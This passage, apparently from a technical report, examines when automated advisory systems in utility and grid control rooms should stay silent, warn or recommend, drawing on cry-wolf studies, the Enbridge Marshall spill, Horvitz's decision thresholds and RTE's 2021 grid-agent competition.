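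*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. One group had no aid to warn them of gauge failures, and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

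The results for misses fitted Meyer's account. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms, however, reduced both compliance and reliance. Students with the aid prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure. They also tracked the target worse while that aid was silent, although it never missed a failure, so they could have left the gauge alone until it sounded.

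The false-alarm group heard an alert in 72 of 80 trials, so students may have glanced at the gauge early because they expected an alert, not because they distrusted the silence. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but note that early glances should have made responses faster, and responses were slower. They also suggest that frequent sounds are distracting, or that people notice false alarms more than misses and lose faith in the whole aid.

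A later study by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, removed some of these difficulties. In it, 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3, with a red or green cue before each one. Every cue system made both kinds of error, and students learned after each image whether they had been right, so misses were as visible as false alarms. Changing the negative predictive value from 0.75 to 0.95 did not affect compliance. Changing the positive predictive value did affect reliance, as students gave weight to a green cue when that value was 0.95 but not when it was 0.75.

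In the four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, students relied most on the green light in the group with the lowest PPV, where the NPV was highest. Those experiments could have missed a modest effect of false alarms, because PPV and NPV always moved in opposite directions. The studies support fairly well Meyer's claim that misses leave compliance intact, since they did so in each direct test, but his claim that false alarms leave reliance intact is doubtful. If false warnings also lead operators to watch the raw data more closely when the aid is silent, they may burden a utility beyond the minutes spent on each warning, though in some control rooms the closer monitoring would be welcome.

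More false alarms can even improve performance, within limits. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task while an alerting system monitored for other aircraft on a collision course. They compared an alert that made equal numbers of misses and false alarms with one that gave four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the second, but they identified conflicts more accurately and steered better. However, about 72% of that alert's signals were correct in its simple on-off form, because more than half of the aircraft were real conflicts. The result supports tolerating some false alarms to avoid misses, but it is weak evidence about a utility system whose PPV is 5%.

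### The 70% rule

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon compared 16 studies and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability falls below about 70%. Reliability here means the share of all the aid's outputs, including its silences, that are correct.

The US Federal Aviation Administration needed such a figure for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally with 12 studies and put the crossover at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They tried to establish a similar minimum PPV but couldn't.

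Then they tried to apply the figure. The same software's reliability was above the top of the interval when they counted a large number of aircraft pairs that it had correctly left alone, and below the bottom when they excluded those pairs.

Rare events make this problem worse. The burst detector in the invented example is 99% reliable, even though 99 of every 100 warnings are false. A program that never warned would be 99.99% reliable. The 70% rule comes from experiments in which signals were common. A utility that used it as a pass mark for detectors of rare faults would approve almost any detector.

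### What trust explains

According to many theories, errors lower operators' trust in a system, and lower trust makes them respond to fewer of its warnings. If so, a utility could improve responses by building trust, for instance through training or explanations. But operators might instead estimate how often the warnings are right and act on that estimate, with trust as a by-product. Reassurance would then do little, and the utility would have to reduce false warnings or make warnings easier to check.

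In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey studied 56 students, apparently the same ones as in the first of the four experiments. After practising, the students estimated how many alarms had been correct and marked on a line how much they trusted the alarms. The response rate correlated at 0.65 with estimated accuracy but only 0.35 with trust. Once the analysis controlled for estimated accuracy, trust explained no further variation in the response rate.

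Students' trust ratings were lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and higher at both ends of the range, so they expressed more trust in alarms that were nearly always false than in alarms that were right half the time. They may have been rating how predictable the alarms were. If so, an operator who is sure that a warning is false could still give it a fairly high trust rating.

This is evidence against trust as the explanation, but only in a setting where nobody could check an alarm or learn how the system produced it. The single trust scale may also have missed the kind of trust that affects responses. Wiczorek and Manzey cite conflicting earlier research, including two studies that found a close link between trust and responses and one that found little evidence that trust explained the effect. Until this is settled, a utility learns more from recording whether operators check, act on or dismiss each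 warning than from asking whether they trust the system.

### From students to operators

Most of this evidence comes from students who worked for an hour or two for a few euros or dollars, or for course credit. The experiments isolate causes well. Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups and kept the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate fixed, so the differences between groups came from how common faults were. There is no obvious reason trained operators would be immune to such effects, or to the effect of an extra task.

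The numbers from those experiments may not apply to control rooms. The rarest fault occurred once in 20 containers, and the lowest PPV was about ten times that of the burst detector. No student received a hundred false warnings over five weeks before a real one. The students responded with a click, whereas an operator may have to send out a crew or stop a pump. The students also knew the penalty for each error, which operators rarely do.

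Operators also know things that the students in the first experiment could not have known. An operator may know that one chlorine sensor drifts after heavy rain, or that a crew is flushing pipes that morning. Operators can therefore often tell true warnings from false ones that look identical to the software. This should make them better than students at judging warnings with the same PPV, and Cincinnati's 97% is encouraging. But the same knowledge can also lead an operator to explain away a true warning.

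### Seventeen hours of true alarms

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline ruptured in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan, while its owner, Enbridge, was finishing a planned shutdown. Operators in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, received several alarms. They attributed the alarms to column separation, a gap in the liquid inside the pipe, which can also produce low pressure and leak alarms. Operators close such a gap by pumping in more oil.

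Michigan Public (2012) reports that the operators restarted the line twice, pumping for an hour the first time and at least 45 minutes the second. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the spill at 843,444 gallons, 81% of which the operators pumped into the broken line during the two restarts. The mistake went uncorrected through two shift changes. According to Canada's National Energy Board, the control centre learned of the rupture from a telephone call more than 17 hours after it happened.

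The operators had some grounds for their first guess. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that the line had three column separations in the previous 12 months, the latest about a month earlier. Ruptures are far rarer. The article also quotes Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, who estimates that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. The estimate is for pipelines in general, and nobody has published Enbridge's own false alarm rate for the months before the spill.

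The spill doesn't prove that false alarms caused the delay. The National Energy Board notes that the company didn't follow its approved procedures, and NTSB's *Marshall, Michigan* attributes both the rupture and the long release to "pervasive organizational failures." The spill also differs from the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory, because the operators did respond to the alarms, acting on the more familiar of two explanations.

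Column separation was the more likely cause at first, but an hour of pumping should have closed a gap. When the trouble persisted, the operators should have used Bayes' rule to raise their estimate of the probability of a rupture. They also tested their explanation by running the line, which was harmless if the cause was column separation but disastrous if it was a rupture, when keeping the line shut would have been safe in either case.

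More alarms of the same kind could not have corrected the mistake, because either a leak or column separation could explain the low pressure. An advisory system might have helped by tracking how much more oil had entered the line than had left it, and comparing that volume with the largest void that column separation could plausibly leave.

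## A decision rule for silence, warning and recommendation

An advisory system that compared the oil entering and leaving the pipeline near Marshall would still have needed a rule for how large a gap justified a warning and when to recommend keeping the line shut. Decision theory provides a rule that combines the probability of a problem with the harm that silence, a warning or a recommendation would do or prevent, both if the problem is real and if it isn't.

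### Thresholds from an email assistant

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz set out the rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut analysed each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. It could then open the calendar and fill in the details, or do nothing.

There are four possible outcomes, because the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the help or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utilities are:

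Acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Not acting: p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)

The program should choose the option with the higher value. Doing nothing is better when p is near 0 and acting is better when p is near 1, so at some threshold, p*, the two are equal. Solving for it gives:

p* = C / (C + B)

C is the loss from a needless action and B is the gain from a needed one, both compared with doing nothing. If B and C are equal, the program should act when p, the probability that action is needed, is above 50%. If B is nine times C, it should act when p is above 10%.

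The threshold depends on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. The threshold falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the program fails to help. A disturbance in a control room has both effects at once, so a designer can't determine from the rule alone whether the system should speak more or less in a crisis. That depends on whether the harm from interrupting operators grows faster than the harm from failing to help them.

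LookOut's third option was to ask whether the user wanted an appointment. A needless question is usually less annoying than a needless calendar window, but when the user does want help, asking is slower than providing it. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants help is middling. The program does nothing below a lower threshold, asks between that threshold and an upper one, and acts above the upper one. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, derived a similar rule for doctors much earlier, with one probability of disease above which a doctor should order a test and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing.

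Silence, warning and recommendation are adapted from Horvitz's three options and match them only loosely. In LookOut, the uncertainty was about what the user wanted, so asking the user could resolve it. An operator who gets a warning may have no better information than the software about whether a main has burst, and has to investigate. LookOut's strongest option was to do the task itself, whereas an operator still has to carry out a recommendation. The calculation still applies because it requires only probabilities and a value for each outcome.

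### A worked example in losses

In a control room, losses are easier to count than benefits, because the best outcome is usually that nothing happens. The losses in this example are invented, and their unit doesn't matter because multiplying them all by ten would leave the thresholds unchanged.

| Output | Loss if there is a problem | Loss if there is no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 100 | 0 |
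| Warning | 30 | 2 |
| Recommendation, right remedy | 10 | 5 |
| Recommendation, wrong remedy | 80 | 5 |

A warning about a real problem still has a loss of 30 because the operator must spend time finding a remedy. A correct recommendation saves most of that time. A wrong one is nearly as bad as silence, since the operator may carry it out and lose the chance to do something better. When nothing is wrong, a recommendation has a higher loss than a warning because the operator has more to check and might take an unnecessary action.

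Suppose that when there is a problem, the system's recommendations are right 90% of the time. The average loss from recommending is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17 if there is a problem, and 5 if there isn't. For a problem probability p, the expected losses are:

Silence: 100p

Warning: 30p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 28p

Recommendation: 17p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 12p

Silence and warning are equally good at p = 2/72 (about 2.8%), and warning and recommendation are equally good at p = 3/16 (about 18.8%). The system should stay silent when p is below 2.8%, warn when it is between 2.8% and 18.8%, and recommend when it is above 18.8%.

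| Probability of a problem | Silence | Warning | Recommendation | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5.1 | Silence |
| 10% | 10.0 | 4.8 | 6.2 | Warning |
| 40% | 40.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 | Recommendation |

With these losses, the system should warn even when a problem is quite unlikely. Warnings right at the threshold would be worth giving even though 97 in 100 of them would be false. But the hypothetical burst detector whose warnings were right 0.9% of the time would fall below the threshold, so it should stay silent under these losses. Cincinnati's alerts, about 5% of which reflected a real change in water quality, would be above the threshold.

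The thresholds assume calibration, meaning that about 10% of the cases the system rates at 10% probability turn out to be real problems. If only 2% of them do, the system will warn when it should be silent.

### Confidence in the problem and in the remedy

The upper threshold also depends on q, the probability that the recommended remedy is right. If there is a problem, the average loss is 10q + 80(1 − q), or 80 − 70q, from recommending and 30 from warning. Recommending is therefore better only if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Below that, warning is better than recommending even when the system is certain that something is wrong.

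| Chance that the remedy is right | Recommend if the probability of a problem is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 75% | 55% |
| 71% or less | Never |

A system that displays a single "confidence" figure hides this difference. A reading of 95% might mean that an overload is almost certain, or that moving 150 megawatts from plant X to plant Y would almost certainly fix it. The first justifies interrupting the operator, but the system needs the second to justify recommending an action.

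An average value of q can also mislead. The grid agent fully repaired 17 of 39 test cases (44%), far too few to justify recommendations under these losses. But a power-flow calculation can show in advance which proposed grid repairs would work. If a repair passes this check, q may be well above 71%; otherwise it is close to zero. The system should estimate q for each proposal, recommend those that pass and only warn for the rest. Models of water networks are poorer and provide a weaker check, so q will stay lower there even when the detector is good.

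A system can also make its recommendation less precise. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar safeguard in a simulated formaldehyde plant tested with 47 participants. One model, built from expert knowledge, picked the procedure with the highest expected utility and gave a range for the control setting. A second model, trained by trial and error, calculated an exact setting. The participant saw the exact setting only if it fell inside the first model's range, and otherwise saw the procedure and the range. Agreement between two models is some evidence that a remedy is right, though both can be wrong if they rely on the same faulty sensor.

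Advisory systems in use don't necessarily produce either probability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) discusses TenneT's GridOptions and lists uncertainty quantification among the things such systems still need.

### Vista and the value of information

NASA applied expected utility in a control room several years before Horvitz described LookOut. According to *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995), the Vista project began in 1991 to help flight engineers in Houston monitor the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems, and its second version went into service in 1993. When an engine developed a fault while firing, the engineers had little time to decide whether to shut it down. Letting it run could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, but stopping it too early could force the crew to ditch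 in the ocean.

*Vista Goes Online* (Barry, Horvitz and colleagues) describes how the software weighed four actions: continue, stop, or switch to one of two backup configurations. A Bayesian network, a model of how each fault affects the readings, first turned the incoming data into a probability for every fault, including sensor failures. The software then calculated each action's expected utility across all the faults. The engineers saw separate rankings of the faults by probability and the actions by expected utility.

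The two rankings can conflict, as they would have at Marshall. Suppose column separation has a probability of 80% and a rupture 20%. Pumping causes a loss of 5 if the cause is column separation and 1,000 if it is a rupture, while keeping the line shut causes a loss of 20 or 50. The expected loss is 204 for pumping and 26 for keeping the line shut. Keeping the line shut is therefore the better action, even though column separation is the more likely cause. A system that diagnosed the fault first and then looked up its remedy would have recommended pumping.

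Horvitz and Barry also worked out which readings to put on the screen. Their measure, the expected value of revealed information, compares the action an expert would choose with an extra reading to the action they would choose without it. The software judges both actions using all the data it has, including data the expert hasn't seen. If the action stays the same, the reading has no value.

Reading also takes time, so a second measure subtracts the loss caused by delay. Suppose an operator is about to lower plant X's output, and the software has data showing that plant X cannot respond in time. If that action has an expected loss of 80 and the best alternative has one of 10, telling the operator is worth 70. If the message takes a minute to read and each minute of delay adds a loss of 5, the net value is 65. If the same fact is on a page that takes 15 minutes to work through, the delay adds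 a loss of 75, and the operator would do better without the page.

This gives a reason for silence besides avoiding false alarms. Even a warning that is certain to be true can be worthless if the operator has already arranged for a generator to start. To recognise such cases, the software needs a model of what the operator knows and intends. Horvitz and Barry tried to build one for less experienced staff. They asked expert trainers to take the full model of the engine and remove the distinctions that trainees didn't yet make, so that the software could predict what a trainee would believe after seeing given readings. They concede that such models take a lot of work to build.

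The measure captures only the value of information for the current decision. Horvitz and Barry had in mind emergencies in which an engineer acts once, before further evidence arrives. A grid or plant operator makes a series of decisions over hours, so a reading that changes nothing now may still help with diagnosis, as some alarms that need no action do. Vista avoided the worst of this problem by letting engineers open any display, including those the software wasn't showing.

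Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic about Vista. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions with it.

### Who sets the losses

Barry and colleagues took both the fault probabilities and the utilities from surveys of all the NASA flight controllers responsible for monitoring these engine firings. The utilities expressed what experienced controllers felt was the right response to each fault. This gives novices the benefit of experts' judgement, but if the experts share a misconception, the software repeats it in numerical form.

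The controllers could also adjust the software to the situation, for example by selecting whether the firing was critical to the mission, which changed the software's utilities. Sliders set the fault probability at which a detailed diagnosis appeared (50% in one screenshot) and the probability at which the software stopped updating its conclusions (80%). The designers included the second slider because a fault's first symptoms can be the most informative, and later ones may resemble a different fault. In a slower emergency, like the one at Marshall, this setting could make the software ignore evidence that its first diagnosis was wrong.

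Different people bear the losses. The operator is interrupted, the company pays for the crew it sends out, and customers lose their water or power. Operators who set the thresholds alone may give too little weight to customers, and managers who have never worked a night shift may give too little weight to interruptions. A supplier's default settings also reflect a judgement about these losses, even if nobody wrote it down.

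Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly choosing utilities, the values placed on each outcome. The company running the control room can calculate their ratio from the threshold. A 10% warning threshold implies that the benefit of warning of a real problem is nine times the harm of a needless warning, and a 2.8% threshold implies that it is 35 times. A manager who chose 10% to keep the room quiet may think nine is too low for a timely warning of a burst main. Operators and managers can debate this ratio more easily than they can put a value on an outage from scratch.

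### Rare disasters

Averages work well for losses that occur often enough to measure. Suppose the loss of 100 for silence describes an ordinary missed problem, but one missed problem in 10,000 becomes a disaster with a loss of a million. That adds 100 to the average loss from silence. If a warning would always prevent the disaster, the warning threshold falls from 2.8% to 1.2%. If one missed problem in 1,000 becomes a disaster, the average loss from silence is 1,100 and the threshold is 0.19%. At that threshold, the system would give more than 500 false warnings for each true one.

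No single utility misses enough problems to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 missed problems from one in 10,000, yet the choice between these rates changes the threshold by a factor of six. How often the system interrupts therefore depends largely on a rate that no single utility can measure.

Advice can cause disasters too. If one wrong recommendation in 1,000 led to the same loss of a million, the average loss from a wrong recommendation would rise from 80 to 1,080. Even if the recommended remedy were right 90% of the time, the average loss from recommending during a problem would then be 117, compared with 30 for a warning and the original 100 for silence. A designer who counts only the disasters that follow silence will build a system that interrupts and recommends too often.

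Part of the remedy is to include in the loss from silence only the harm that alarms and protection would fail to prevent. For the overloaded line, that loss is mostly the 15 minutes' notice the operator would have had before the alarm. For a slow leak that no alarm detects, it may include all the harm. Engineers can then calculate the thresholds for a range of disaster probabilities. If the best output is the same across the range, uncertainty about the probability doesn't affect the decision. If the best output changes, the formula alone can't determine the choice, so the people accountable for the risk should make it and record it.

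### How a threshold changes later responses

The loss of 30 for a warning about a real problem assumes that the operator responds to it. If operators act on only half of the warnings, the average loss is 65 and the warning threshold rises from 2.8% to 5.4%. At the 16% response rate that Manzey and colleagues found when nine alarms in ten were false, the threshold would be about 15%.

But the response rate itself depends on the threshold, because a lower threshold produces more false warnings, which can make people less likely to respond. The usual model compares the cost of protection with the loss from unprotected exposure and assumes that users comply with warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, a study of weather warnings, Roulston and Smith (2004) let compliance depend on the false alarm rate. This changes which threshold gives a forecast the most value.

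This can reverse the answer, as in this invented year. A system assesses 10 situations with a 50% chance of a problem and 200 with a 4% chance, and 13 of the 210 are real problems. If operators always respond, warning every time gives a total loss of 13 × 30 + 197 × 2 = 784. Warning only in the 10 likelier situations misses eight problems and gives a loss of 960, so warning every time is better, as the 2.8% threshold implies. But if the extra 200 warnings cause operators to respond to only 60% of all warnings, the loss from warning every time rises to 1,148. Warning only in the 10 likelier situations is better if warning every time would reduce the response rate below about 81%.

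Recent experiments suggest that people respond more to advice they get less often, although the effect varies. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) gave one group of online participants advice at random moments. Those who happened to get less advice tended to follow it more, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. The correlation between how often participants got advice and how often they accepted it was a modest −0.23.

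Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that the effect of withholding advice on whether people accept later advice depends on how they rate their own expertise. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. About half were told that the AI would advise only when this was likely to help, and it then withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions. Among participants who rated their own financial expertise highly, acceptance was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the others, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

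Control room operators presumably resemble the confident group, so the result favours restraint. However, it comes from a 15-minute session about money in which all the advice was good. Nobody has measured how a threshold changes operators' responses over months, and a utility would need that measurement to calculate the best threshold.

### Systems that learn when to advise

Software can use past decisions to learn when advice helps, instead of asking people to specify losses. Noti and Chen tested this with 1,096 participants, who estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. Each participant first made an estimate alone. A program trained on 6,250 earlier human predictions then decided whether to show an algorithm's estimate, and the participant could revise their own. The program showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases, and it chose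 correctly between showing and withholding 74.1% of the time.

These participants scored 0.781 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.770 for those who always saw the algorithm's estimate, 0.755 for those who saw it at random and 0.719 for those who never saw it. Selective advice therefore scored slightly higher than constant advice, but lower than the algorithm alone, which scored 0.801.

Selective advice changed the mix of errors more than it changed the average score. Participants wrongly rated 23% of the harmless defendants as high-risk, compared with 38% under constant advice, but they missed 51% of the defendants who did break the terms, compared with 42%. The program had learned to give advice whenever the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth, which treats both kinds of error alike. In a control room where a miss is 50 times as bad as a false warning, having fewer false warnings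 but more misses could do more harm overall, even if the average score improved.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off among 259 clinicians asked to treat patients with acute breathing problems. For diagnoses that the AI was likely to get wrong, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when clinicians saw its mostly wrong predictions. Accuracy rose to 55% when the AI withheld those predictions and told clinicians it was deferring to them. But clinicians then failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, about as often as when they saw the predictions (41%) and more often than without AI (31%).

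The software in that study used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system could do, and the misses still rose. People who know that an AI has withheld a prediction don't necessarily decide as they would have without the AI. The loss assigned to silence therefore has to reflect how operators decide when they work with the system, so a utility can't take it from records made before installation.

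Programming tools provide the largest set of real decisions. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) adapted Horvitz's threshold to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. A suggestion is worth showing only if the programmer is likely enough to accept it, given the time it takes to check and the time it would save. Checking time was almost impossible to predict, so they relied on the probability of acceptance. In records of 168,000 suggestions to 535 programmers, their method could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and the programmers had rejected 95% of those. Copilot later included a minimal version of the method.

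In a smaller set of sessions, 21 programmers also labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or reading documentation. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. An advisory system that can't tell whether the operator is on the phone to a field crew is probably also worse at predicting whether the operator will accept its advice.

Mozannar and colleagues also found that using acceptance as the reward for choosing suggestions can lower their quality. Control room operators readily accept recommendations to do what they were going to do anyway, so a system that learns from acceptance will make more of these recommendations, even though they have no value by Vista's measure.

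Another approach, learning to defer, trains a model to hand over the cases that a person would judge better. In its basic form, the model defers when the person is at least as likely to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops the usual assumption that the person is equally reliable all day. It cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Its model estimates the expert's current reliability from their recent record of right and wrong answers. The model beat standard methods at classifying photographs, reading chest X-rays and detecting hate speech, but the experts were simulated. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead estimates reliability from the work a person has already done.

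Neither method transfers directly to a 12-hour shift in a control room. A water operator may go weeks between confirmed bursts, which leaves no recent record to learn from, and an advisory system can't take over the decision when the operator is tired. It could adjust its thresholds instead. If fatigue slows the search for a remedy so much that the loss after a warning about a real problem rises from 30 to 50, the threshold for recommending falls from about 19% to 8%. But a tired operator is also less likely to notice that a recommendation is wrong, which pushes the threshold back up.

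## When to interrupt: lead time and limited attention

The thresholds for warning and recommending depend on how likely a problem is, but they don't determine when to send the message. A correct warning is useless if it comes too late for any remedy to work, and of little use if it comes so early that nobody can tell which remedy the grid will need. It can also reach an operator who is busy with something more urgent.

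### The last useful moment

In the example of the overloaded power line, the flow passes the normal rating at 15:15, and PJM's rules would give the operator until 15:30 to reduce it below that rating. Suppose plants X and Y need 12 minutes to change their output, and phoning them takes 2. The operator then has to decide by 15:16. If investigating a warning takes 3 minutes, and finding and simulating a remedy takes 8, the warning has to arrive by 15:05. A recommendation that takes 5 minutes to check can arrive as late as 15:11.

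The conventional alarm at 15:15 leaves one minute for the decision, so the operator would need a faster remedy, such as switching a line. If the warning comes at noon, the forecast may show only that some line in the area will probably overload during the afternoon. Which one could depend on the wind, so lowering plant X's output might relieve the wrong line.

Now suppose that at 15:05 the operator is on the phone about another line that is above its load dump rating, an overload that PJM's operators must correct within 5 minutes. A warning about the first line would interrupt a more urgent job. The system could stay silent until the call ends and then send a recommendation, provided it can do so by 15:11, or it could warn a colleague.

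The last useful moment also moves with the remedy, so no single lead time suits every problem.

### A competition with an attention budget

The French grid company RTE built lead time and limited attention into the rules of a competition in 2021. In earlier rounds, contestants wrote programs, called agents, that ran a simulated grid without human help. *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022) explains that these agents had improved but were still far from perfect, so operators would not trust them to run a grid alone. The new round therefore asked agents to signal when they might fail.

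*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and the results. The simulation advances in five-minute steps, and the test covered 24 separate weeks. About once a day, a program called the opponent disconnects one of ten lines for two to eight hours. A line that stays overloaded too long (for example, 15 minutes) disconnects automatically, which can overload others. The agent can switch lines, rearrange substations or change the output of power plants. It fails as soon as any customers lose power.

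The organisers call the agents' signals alarms, but "warnings" is the clearer word, since the signals name no action. Each one uses up part of an attention budget, a limit on how often the agent may interrupt:

After a warning: budget − 1

After a five-minute step without a warning: budget + 1.5/288, up to a maximum of 3

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day. An agent with a full budget can send three warnings in a row but must then wait 16 hours to send a fourth.

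A warning counts only if it comes 10 to 60 minutes before the failure, ideally 35. The organisers reasoned that in the last 10 minutes an operator has no time to study the situation, and that a warning more than an hour ahead is not selective enough. The agent must also name one of three areas of the grid, and it loses a third of the points if the area is wrong. An agent that completes the week without a failure scores 100 for its warnings, and one that fails without a valid warning scores −200. Warnings make up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid makes up the rest.

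### How the timing was scored

The formula in the paper reduces the score in proportion to the distance from 35 minutes. The scores in the paper's own results don't fit it. They fit a squared penalty, where d is the number of minutes between the warning and the ideal moment:

Score = 100 × (1 − (d/25)²) × area factor

Four warnings from the results show the difference. Both formulas here include the two-thirds factor for a wrong area.

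| Minutes before failure | Linear penalty | Squared penalty | Score in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| 40 | 53 | 64 | 64 |
| 20 | 27 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 15 | 13 | 24 | 24 |

With full marks for the area, the linear formula would give 60, 80, 40 and 20, which don't match either. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, from the platform that ran the contest, also uses the squared penalty. The journal version by Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) repeats the linear formula alongside the same scores.

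The squared version penalizes small errors less. A warning 10 minutes off the ideal loses 16% of its points instead of 40%. At the edge of the window, however, the score drops far more sharply than an operator's chances of saving the grid would. In one February week, the two leading agents failed within five minutes of each other. The runner-up had warned 15 minutes ahead and scored 24, while the winner had warned 10 minutes ahead and scored −200.

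### What the best agents managed

The best agent and the runner-up each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. In the 8 weeks that each failed, the best agent gave a valid warning in 5 and the runner-up in 4. These results are well above chance. The best agent averaged 0.63 warnings a day, and random warnings at that rate would land in a given 50-minute window about 2% of the time. The true chance rate is somewhat higher, because warnings and failures both tend to follow the loss of a line.

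The agents were much worse at naming the area. Only one of the nine valid warnings earned full marks for it, whereas guessing at random among three areas would have earned full marks on three warnings on average. The platform's code withholds full marks from a warning that names several areas, so some of the other eight may have been too broad rather than wrong. Either way, an operator would not have had a reliable idea of where to look.

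Most of the warnings did not come before a failure. The runner-up averaged 0.78 warnings a day. If the two agents' averages cover all the time they kept the grid running, the best agent sent about 83 warnings and the runner-up about 106. About one in 17 of the best agent's warnings would then have been useful, and one in 27 of the runner-up's, which is close to the positive predictive value of the water-quality alerts in Cincinnati. Some of the other warnings may have pointed to real dangers that the agent then averted.

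Both agents used about half of what the budget allowed or less, but the runner-up had less than one unit left 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the best agent. The runner-up's warnings came in clusters, as alarms do. In one January week, it sent its last warning 75 minutes before it failed, which was too early to count, and it had no budget for another. The best agent survived the same evening with a sequence of four actions. It did not fail until 95 minutes before the end of the week, and it had enough budget left to warn 20 minutes ahead.

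Running out of budget sometimes helped the agents. In two other weeks, both sent their last warning at nearly the ideal time, but Marot and colleagues suspect that the agents would have sent more if they had had any budget left.

### A simple rule and a better agent

The organisers also tried a very simple rule that warns when a line is out of service and there is an overload. They tested it on 24 month-long scenarios with two agents, one that did nothing and one that used simulations to look for repairs. Neither agent got through a single month, so each failed 24 times. The rule gave a valid warning for 14 of the do-nothing agent's failures, but for only 10 of the other agent's.

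The organisers then improved the rule by adding a forecast. The rule now also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might attack, and warned if that would cause a serious overload. Valid warnings rose to 21 of 24 for the passive agent but only to 13 of 24 for the active one.

If nobody acts, an overload on a weakened grid nearly always ends in failure, so it is a good reason to warn. But an agent that makes repairs will clear many overloads itself, and a rule that warns about every overload will use up the operator's limited attention on those too. The remaining failures are the ones the agent couldn't prevent, and they are harder to predict.

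*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) provides some independent support. The study sorted about 40,000 failures of three agents into five groups. More than half of a do-nothing agent's failures fell into a group with many disconnected lines, where the most heavily loaded line averaged 143% of its limit just before failure. None of them fell into the group with the most rearranged substations, where the average was only 103%. A rule that looks for large overloads would have a weaker signal in the second group.

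Defining a problem as what would happen "if nobody acts" is right for counting hits, but to decide whether to interrupt, the system must also estimate whether the operator will deal with the problem unaided. The best agent in the competition made this kind of estimate about itself, searching for sequences of up to four actions and warning only when none of them would relieve the overload. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that the third-placed agent got early notice of danger from its planning method, which already looked several moves ahead.

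### The missing operator

No human operators took part in the competition, so a "valid" warning is one that came at the right time by the organisers' definition. Nobody tested whether operators could save the grid in the 35 minutes it gave them. The budget of 1.5 warnings a day is also an assumption. The usual target for conventional alarms works out at about 144 a day. Warnings that require a half-hour study should be much rarer than alarms that only require turning a valve, but the organisers did not derive their figure from measurements of operators.

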